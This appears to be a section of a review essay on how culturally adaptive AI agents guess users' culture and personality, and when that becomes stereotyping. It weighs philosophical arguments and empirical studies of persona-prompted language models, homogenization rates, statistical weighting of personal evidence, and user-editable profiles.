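Shen and colleagues include personality in each user's profile to avoid treating everyone from a culture alike. Their system describes a user with one cultural category and a high or low rating on each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In one example, the model plays an agreeable, introverted Japanese person who prefers small conversations at a birthday party, but it could give a different answer for an outgoing Japanese person.

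If the user's culture is unknown, the system estimates the probability of each category from the conversation and picks the highest, discarding the other estimates. If the estimates were 40% Japanese, 35% British and 25% Arab, it would treat the user as Japanese despite a 60% chance that they were not. The researchers tested guesses about personality but not about culture. On Chinese television dialogue, accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the trait. If the errors were independent, the system would get all five traits right for only about 17% of people.

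The system then fills in an instruction for the model, using phrases such as "values politeness" or "encourages directness". It also adjusts the model's internal signals with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each signal passes through. At each layer, the gate is

*g* = (1 − α)*m* + α*r*,

where *m* depends only on culture and *r* depends on personality and the words so far. The weight α grows in later layers, so personality has more influence there. During training, the researchers add a penalty if the average gate moves away from *m*. The model can therefore vary individual words quite freely, but it pays a price for departing from the cultural baseline overall.

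This design is less crude than a rule for each nation, but it still treats culture as the starting point and the individual as a deviation from it. Shen and colleagues recommend treating culture and personality as uncertain and letting users control the settings, but their own method does not fully follow the first recommendation because it picks the single most likely culture.

### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

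Better data could correct many of these faults, but one objection would remain. Suppose most people from a country prefer formal address, and an agent therefore addresses a user from that country formally. Some philosophers think this can wrong the user even though the generalisation is true.

In work published in 2013 and 2015, the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argued that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to available evidence of how they have shaped their own lives through their choices, and not predicting their choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves. Group statistics are compatible with both requirements, as long as they don't crowd out evidence about the person.

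On this account, an agent that knows nothing else about a user may open with a formal greeting. An agent that keeps using titles after the user has written several relaxed messages is ignoring evidence of what the user prefers. Agents that remember past conversations have more of this evidence, so they have less excuse for relying on nationality. Eidelson's second requirement matters more when an agent gives advice. If a young woman asks whether to take a job abroad, and the agent assumes that someone from her country will do as her parents wish, it treats her decision as already made.

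The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In a much-discussed case from 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a private club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Philosophers usually suppose that most of the Black men in the club worked there, so that the odds favoured her guess that Franklin did too. Basu thinks the moral stakes raise the amount of evidence someone needs before forming such a belief, so favourable odds may not be enough.

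Georgi Gardiner replied in 2018 that ordinary standards of evidence already explain what is wrong in cases like this. The odds may support "he probably works here", but not "he works here". Franklin's account also favours a simpler explanation. He recalled that all the attendants wore uniforms, so the woman disregarded evidence about him that was in front of her.

Basu's argument doesn't transfer easily to agents because it is unclear whether software has beliefs. But agents can also be designed to treat a probability as a fact. A system that categorizes a user as "Japanese" based on a 40% chance makes the same kind of inference as the woman in the club, with lower odds of being right.

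Erin Beeghly doubts that any single principle of this kind can explain why stereotyping is wrong. In 2018 she argued against the theory that stereotyping is wrong exactly when it fails to treat people as individuals. People often rely on stereotypes harmlessly, for example when they offer a bus seat to someone who looks old. If Beeghly is right, critics of adaptive agents have to identify the specific wrong in each case, such as an insult, a lost opportunity or a reinforced hierarchy. That seems reasonable, and it would mean that some kinds of adaptation are wrong and others are not.

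### The case for generalising

Defenders of adaptation reply that nobody can avoid generalising. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2003 that even apparently individual judgments rest on generalisations. An agent that gives brief answers to someone who writes brief messages relies on the generalisation that people who write briefly usually want brief answers, although some write briefly only because they are typing on a phone.

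Rehm makes a similar argument with language teaching. Students of German learn the standard form rather than the dialect of Bavarian farmers. Standard German is an idealisation, but it helps them talk to Germans. A standardised picture of German manners might be useful in the same way, even if few Germans fully match it. The analogy works best when a user wants to learn about a culture, as with the farewell gift. It is weaker when the agent uses the picture to decide how to treat a German, since a language teacher doesn't tell native speakers how they talk.

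An agent that ignores culture also generalises, because it treats everyone like the people its designers had in mind. The cartoon dog interrupted Japanese students because it was designed around an assumption about silence that suited the Americans. Removing adaptation would therefore give some groups worse service, often those with the least influence over design. This is the strongest argument for adaptation, but it shows only that designers should consider other cultures, not that the agent has to guess each user's culture. The dog could have waited longer before speaking to anyone, or asked the students whether they wanted a topic.

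Adapting to a user's culture mostly burdens people who are unusual for their group, whereas a bad default burdens whole groups. An Indian user who doesn't follow cricket may find an occasional cricket metaphor no more than tiresome. But if every shop, school and health service uses a similar model, that user will meet the same wrong assumption everywhere. Similarly, a job applicant whose face a model rates as incompetent would be at a disadvantage with every employer that used the model.

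Members of a culture also disagree about its norms. An agent that tells a user what people in a community expect may side with the majority or the older generation in an argument the user is trying to have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an established norm can perpetuate discrimination. Someone who asks how to refuse an arranged marriage needs to know what relatives expect, but may not want an agent that has learned to prefer whatever those relatives expect.

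The case for adaptation therefore depends on what the agent changes. A longer pause or a more formal greeting does little harm if it is wrong, and the user can see it and object. Extra information, such as clothing advice added to an answer about sunscreen, leaves the original answer intact. Leaving something out because of a user's culture, such as contraception from a list of medical options, is much harder to defend because the user may not know that anything is missing.

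### What more accuracy would not fix

An adaptive agent can be accurate about the user's culture, about what is typical of that culture, and about whether the typical behaviour suits the user. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. Suppose an agent goes from identifying 80% of users' cultures correctly to identifying all of them. If each culture's norm suits 60% of its members, 40% of users would still get a norm that doesn't suit them.

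Greater accuracy would not have solved every problem in the face studies either. Microsoft nearly closed the gaps in its gender classifier's error rates, but this did not help people who were neither men nor women. A more accurate orientation classifier or Uyghur alarm would have exposed more of the people at risk.

Cultural adaptation is often more benign than these uses, because the user is usually present and may benefit from a good guess. But accuracy is harder to define, because the right manner for the same person can change within a day. A gender label can be compared with what the person reports. Rehm describes Justine Cassell's view that people switch between cultural habits as they move between settings, such as a board meeting and a family dinner. Habits also change over the years. In a 2018 experiment, Birgit Lugrin and colleagues expected Japanese students to prefer a robot with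 Japanese manners, but students recruited at a German university showed no discomfort with a more individualist one. They had apparently grown used to life in Germany. An agent that correctly identified them as Japanese and knew what most people in Japan prefer could still have changed its behavior unnecessarily.

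## How much do culturally adaptive models stereotype, and what reduces it?

Guessing from a user's group becomes stereotyping when the agent neglects evidence about the user. Zhong and colleagues tried to measure how much language models treat individuals as typical members of their groups. They found that a demographic profile usually made a model's answers more accurate on average. It also moved them towards the group's typical answers, though this second finding is hard to interpret.

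### A thousand people and 55 questions

The people came from the World Values Survey, an international survey that asked them about subjects such as religion, trust and politics between 2017 and 2022. Zhong and colleagues picked 1,000 respondents at random, and five questions from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the 55 questions under three conditions. In the first, they had no information about the person. In the second, they read a profile listing attributes such as age, education, occupation, social class and continent. In the third, they read a conversation of up to five turns in which a user with those attributes asked a chatbot for career or investment advice.

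The main measure of success, "value alignment accuracy", is a correlation, not a percentage of correct answers. Zhong and colleagues correlated the model's 55 answers with each person's 55, then averaged the results over all 1,000 people. A score of 1 would mean the two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly. A model can score well above zero without knowing anything about the person, because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions.

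The "homogenization rate" measures stereotyping as the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to the group centroid than the person's own answers were. The centroid is the median answer to each question among people who share an attribute, such as an age group. The human baseline is the same rate with another random member of the group in the model's place, and it was about 50%.

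The table gives accuracy first and then the homogenization rate. The dialogue rates are averages over the two kinds of conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Rate, profile | Rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
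| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models. Qwen2.5-72B was the most accurate model when given a profile, and it also had the highest homogenization rate. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had a higher homogenization rate than the smaller one, though two families are too few to establish a trend.

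A model that gave everyone the same middling answers could also get a high rate, since middling answers are close to the median of most groups. Zhong and colleagues therefore shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five models, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones for all six attributes they tested, so these models did lean towards the user's own group. The test doesn't show how much of an 80% rate comes from that lean and how much comes from giving everyone middling answers.

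### Why 50% is the wrong target

Suppose a group's median answer to a question is 7, and one member answers 3. A model that guesses 5 for that person has moved halfway from the median to the person's answer, but the guess still counts as homogenizing because it is closer to the median than the person's answer is. With a single question, every guess above 3 and below 11 counts as homogenizing for the same reason.

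The human baseline doesn't help much here. It has to be about 50%, because two people picked at random from the same group are equally likely to be the one closer to the middle. That figure reflects how people vary and doesn't show how a good predictor would behave. A predictor that matched every person exactly would have a rate of 0%. A predictor that had only group data and gave everyone the group's median would have a rate of nearly 100%, even though the median is a sensible prediction from that data.

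The 83.2% rate therefore partly reflects missing information and is not the share of users whom Qwen2.5-72B stereotyped. A profile with half a dozen attributes leaves most of a person's values unknown, so leaning towards the group is reasonable. To show that a model leans too far, a study would need to compare it with a statistical predictor given the same profile, which Zhong and colleagues did not do.

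Two of their other results are stronger evidence of stereotyping. They compared how much groups differed in the models' answers with how much they differed in people's answers. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, by about 3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 77% for QwQ-32B. A lack of information about individuals can't justify making groups look more different than they are. On this measure, GPT-5.1 understated the differences by about 5%, so its rate of 80.8% may be mostly ordinary caution.

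Giving Qwen2.5-7B a person's profile lowered its accuracy from 0.599 to 0.550, yet its answers were still closer to the centroid than the person's own answers in 69.4% of cases. The evidence that demographics caused this pull toward the centroid is weaker for this model, because the shuffling test was significant for only three of the six attributes.

### Leaving the group without reaching the person

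Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenization rate for every model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of attributes cues a group prototype, whereas a conversation adds evidence about the individual to the same facts. If that fully explained the drop, the answers should also have become more like the person's own.

GPT-5.1's stereotyping rate fell from 80.8% with a profile to 44.1% with an investment conversation and 20.7% with a career conversation. Its accuracy also fell, from 0.613 to 0.574 and 0.539. With either conversation, it was less accurate than with no information (0.584). The same was true of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

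The way the researchers made the conversations probably explains much of this. GPT-5 played the users based on their demographic profiles, without seeing their survey answers. In one conversation, it played a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia and asked whether a certificate in Excel, bookkeeping or project administration would raise his pay fastest. The real clerk never asked this, and the question couldn't reveal what he thinks about religion or immigration. The model can still react to it, so its answers can move away from the group's in a direction unrelated to his views.

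Noise can also lower the homogenization rate. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of any model, but also the lowest accuracy with a profile or a conversation. When asked how much confidence the Serbian clerk had in elections, it chose the third of four options, on the low-confidence side, after reading his profile. After the investment conversation, its explanation gave "None at all" as the answer, but it selected the option for a great deal. Answers like these are unlikely to be near any group's median, but they aren't tailored to the individual either.

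Longer conversations lowered the rate more in some models than in others. With 200 users and only career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one turn and 80.5% after three, then dropped to 23.6% after all five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more steadily, from 61.6% to 56.8% to 36.6%. Qwen2.5-72B's hardly changed and was still 72.9% after five turns. Most of the demographic words came in the user's first message, so extra demographic detail can't account for the drops. Zhong and colleagues attribute them to the growing amount of personal content, but that content was invented in these conversations.

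The study also tested four models on 80 real conversations from the PRISM dataset. For three of the models, answers based on a conversation were further from the group's typical answers than answers based on a profile. Using real conversations removes the worry about invented users, but the main worry remains because the test didn't measure whether the answers matched what those users believed.

### How well models know the groups

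Leaning towards a group's typical views does less harm if the model gets those views right. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do, using the survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore. They asked models to play a typical member of a subgroup, such as Chinese Buddhist Singaporeans, and predict that subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1 got 57.4% right.

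Further training on other subgroups' answers raised the average accuracy of seven smaller open models from 45.0% to 62.4% on combinations of attributes that were not in their training data. Before this training, the models did best on younger, male, Chinese and Christian subgroups. Their accuracy was about 49% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24 and 38% for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the gaps between subgroups in accuracy but widened them in the size of the errors. Both claims depend on measuring the gaps in relative terms. In their breakdown by age and ethnicity, the difference in average error between the best- and worst-served subgroups shrank from 8.1% of the answer scale to 7.0%. It grew from 26% to 33% as a share of the worst subgroup's error, because that error had also fallen. The accuracy gap in the same breakdown grew from 10.8 to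 12.5 percentage points but shrank in relative terms. Training helped every subgroup listed, but whether it made the models fairer depends on which of these comparisons matters.

Training a model on a group's most common answer also teaches it to give that answer to anyone with the group's label, even if only a minority of the group chose it. When asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy, people aged 25 to 34 most often answered 5 out of 10, while people over 65 most often answered 10. Tan and colleagues warn that their method could encourage people to treat group membership as if it determined what someone thinks. On 49 of the 214 questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer, so a label would have added no information.

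Open-ended answers show a further problem that fixed-option surveys can hide. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a member of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers told the models to answer as one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a person with impaired vision.

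For several identities, the models sounded more like people imitating the group than like its members. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. The effect was also strong for white people, whose race others mention more often than they do themselves. It was absent when the models judged whether a message was offensive, a task in which the prompted identity made little difference to their answers.

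The models' answers also varied less than people's. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five positions the researchers had defined. When it answered as a non-binary person, it tended to describe how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, whereas the human participants disagreed about pronouns and used different ones.

Some simple changes helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often made its answers more like those of Black participants, though not for every model. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, turned the text into gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's. When the aim was only a wide range of answers, invented individuals with hobbies and pets usually worked better than demographic labels.

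These models are old, but the lack of variety persists. In *Focus Gen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave simulated people demographic details, life stories and individual tastes, then used these simulated people to generate designs. The designs were more varied than a generic assistant's but less varied than those of comparable groups of real people.

### When models have evidence about the person

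Early attempts to reduce stereotyping by giving the model more information about the individual had discouraging results. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o some of a survey respondent's answers and asked it to predict others. The table compares its accuracy for 800 people with that of methods that use no language model.

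| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among people with similar views | 73.7% |

GPT-4o with 200 facts about a person's values did slightly worse than always giving the world's most popular answer. The last row shows that the personal answers contained useful information, but GPT-4o was poor at using it. Adding demographics gave no significant improvement, which suggests that a person's own statements already contain most of the information the group label would have added.

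In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested simulations of real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The full simulations used each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Accuracy was scored by how close the prediction was to the person's real answer, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The full simulations averaged 0.748, simulations given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and random answers averaged 0.629.

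That accuracy score is not very sensitive to individual differences, because an answer near the middle is never far wrong. Peng and colleagues also checked whether the simulations predicted which people would give higher answers than others. The correlation was 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with all 500 answers, so the personal material helped the simulations distinguish people, but only slightly.

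More recent work is more encouraging. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also surveyed them. A revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to 150 questions from a long-running American social survey, after removing questions that overlapped with the material the model had read.

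| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even with a strong model, predicting from demographic profiles was barely better than giving everyone the most popular answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic profile and people's consistency with themselves. With them, the model did as well as a conventional statistical method that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. GPT-4o's trouble with personal evidence in 2024 was evidently not a permanent limit of language models.

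Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping directly by comparing each simulation with a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations built from a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations built from the interview and surveys agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points. This tests stereotyping better than distance from a centroid does, because a simulation can pass only by matching the actual person.

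However, the interview and surveys did not improve predictions in games where participants could share or keep real money, and no version did better than guessing the average choice. This may explain part of the disagreement with Peng and colleagues, whose new studies covered subjects further from the personal material, such as creativity and attitudes to hiring algorithms. An account of someone's life and opinions is good evidence about their other opinions, but weaker evidence about how they will behave when money is at stake.

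Personal statements may even increase homogenization when there are only a few. In a small trial, Zhong and colleagues added short statements such as "this user strongly values family", drawn from the person's real answers, to GPT-5.1's demographic profile. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suspect that the model treated the statements as further signs of group membership. They did not report accuracy for this trial, so it is unclear how much harm the statements did.

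### How much weight personal evidence deserves

Statistics has a standard answer to the question of how far a guess should move from the group towards the person:

estimate = *w* × (own average) + (1 − *w*) × (group mean)

*w* = *n* / (*n* + noise variance / within-group variance)

The own average is the average of what the person's statements suggest, and *n* is the number of statements. The noise variance measures how much a single statement can mislead, for example because the person was in a hurry. The within-group variance measures how much members of the group really differ. The formula weights each source by its reliability, which is one over its variance. The average of *n* statements has a variance of noise variance/*n*, and the group mean, used as a guess about one member, has a variance equal to the within-group variance. Dividing each source's reliability by the total gives *w*.

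Suppose a group's mean preference for formality is 7 out of 10, a user's statements average 3, and the two variances are equal. With no statements, the best estimate is 7. One statement gives *w* = 1/2 and an estimate of 5, and four give *w* = 4/5 and an estimate of 3.8. The last column shows the estimates if the agent never guesses the user's group and starts from an average of 5 for all users, with the same weights for simplicity.

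| Statements | *w* | Estimate, starting from the group's 7 | Estimate, starting from everyone's 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

An agent that moves to 5 after one statement is using the evidence properly, but one that is still at 6.5 after four is stereotyping, because it gives too little weight to what it knows about the user. The homogenization rate doesn't distinguish between the two, since both 5 and 6.5 are closer to 7 than the user's 3 is. A better test would add statements one at a time and measure how quickly the agent's answers move towards the user's own.

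The difference between the two columns of estimates, which is the effect of guessing the group, also shrinks from two points before the user has said anything to 0.4 after four statements. An agent that can wait for a few messages therefore gains little from guessing a user's culture, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that demographics added nothing significant to a person's own statements. The guess matters most in a first message, when the agent is also most likely to get the group wrong.

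The formula needs realistic inputs. A user's casual messages about a spreadsheet are weak evidence of how that user would want a doctor to speak. If the noise variance is nine times the within-group variance, four statements move the estimate only from 7 to about 5.8. Four messages from one hurried afternoon should count as fewer than four, because the same mood affected all of them. The group mean will also be wrong if the model has learned an outsider's picture of the group.

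The formula also works badly when a group is split between two preferences. One clear statement from a person should then settle which preference they hold, but the formula leaves the agent somewhere in between. An agent could handle this by assigning a probability to each preference and updating it with new evidence. None of these studies tested whether chatbots weigh evidence in roughly the right proportions, although Park and colleagues' results show that a recent model can at least adjust in the right direction.

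### Asking, and checking what the agent has inferred

A direct answer to a clear question is much less noisy than a clue in a conversation about something else. If the answer's noise variance is one-ninth of the within-group variance, a single answer gives a weight of 0.9, as much as nine of the ordinary statements in the table together. Asking also lets users decide what to disclose.

Answering questions takes patience, so each question should be informative. If a shopper is equally likely to want any of eight products, three yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining options are enough to identify the right one, while asking about one product at a time could take seven. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) found that the models of the time asked uninformative questions by default. It added a method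 that estimates how much each possible question would reduce the uncertainty and picks the best. In a simplified online shop, the same model then did better with fewer questions. The method may not transfer easily to manners or values, because preferences about them are harder to list than preferences about products.

Most chatbots that remember their users infer traits from past conversations instead of asking. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) checked such inferences against human judgment, using real conversations from 50 users. Models often gave a single remark far too much weight. One request for a translation led a model to infer that a user was learning French, and a made-up cover letter led it to infer that another had five years of marketing experience. Models also judged 20% to 40% more of the inferred traits relevant to a new request than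 people did.

In 54.6% of cases, people judged the final personalised answer no better than a generic one, while AI judges gave the personalised answers inflated scores. A company relying on AI judges might therefore believe its personalisation was working when its users saw no benefit.

A small classifier trained by Zhang and colleagues looks promising. It flags traits that the conversation doesn't support, and the model then revises or removes them. In a trial with 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because the people judging the traits agreed only moderately with one another. The classifier also doesn't check whether a correct trait is relevant to the request.

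### Profiles that users can see and change

Users could correct many mistakes if they knew what the chatbot had assumed about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that reads an open model's internal numbers and shows its apparent guess about the user's age, gender, education and social class. Users can change a guess and ask for a new answer. The team tried the display with 19 people, mostly students and researchers.

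After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to be able to see and change the guesses, although five found it uncomfortable to watch a machine assess them.

Changing the settings exposed several stereotypes. One man who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one after he lowered the social class setting. In the researchers' tests, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, then said there were no direct flights after they set the user's class to low. A woman got better answers when the display described her as a man, and said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her profile.

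Her experience shows that correcting the label in an editable profile fixes a wrong guess but does not change what the model associates with the group, so a woman who corrects "male" to "female" may get a worse answer. Choosing "no information" is not a reliable fix either, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that pushing small models towards that setting could make their answers more stereotyped. Chen and colleagues also had to drop the non-binary option because it was confused with sexual orientation in their training conversations.

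Some participants wanted the chatbot to use a group label. The man with the Maldives trip was annoyed when it assumed he was a woman and suggested dresses, and he would have been happy with conventional advice for men. But he could have got the same result by saying what he likes to wear. Controls for preferences such as formality, budget or level of detail would give users most of the benefit without asking them to pick a group. For example, a traveller could set a price limit without telling the chatbot that they are poor.
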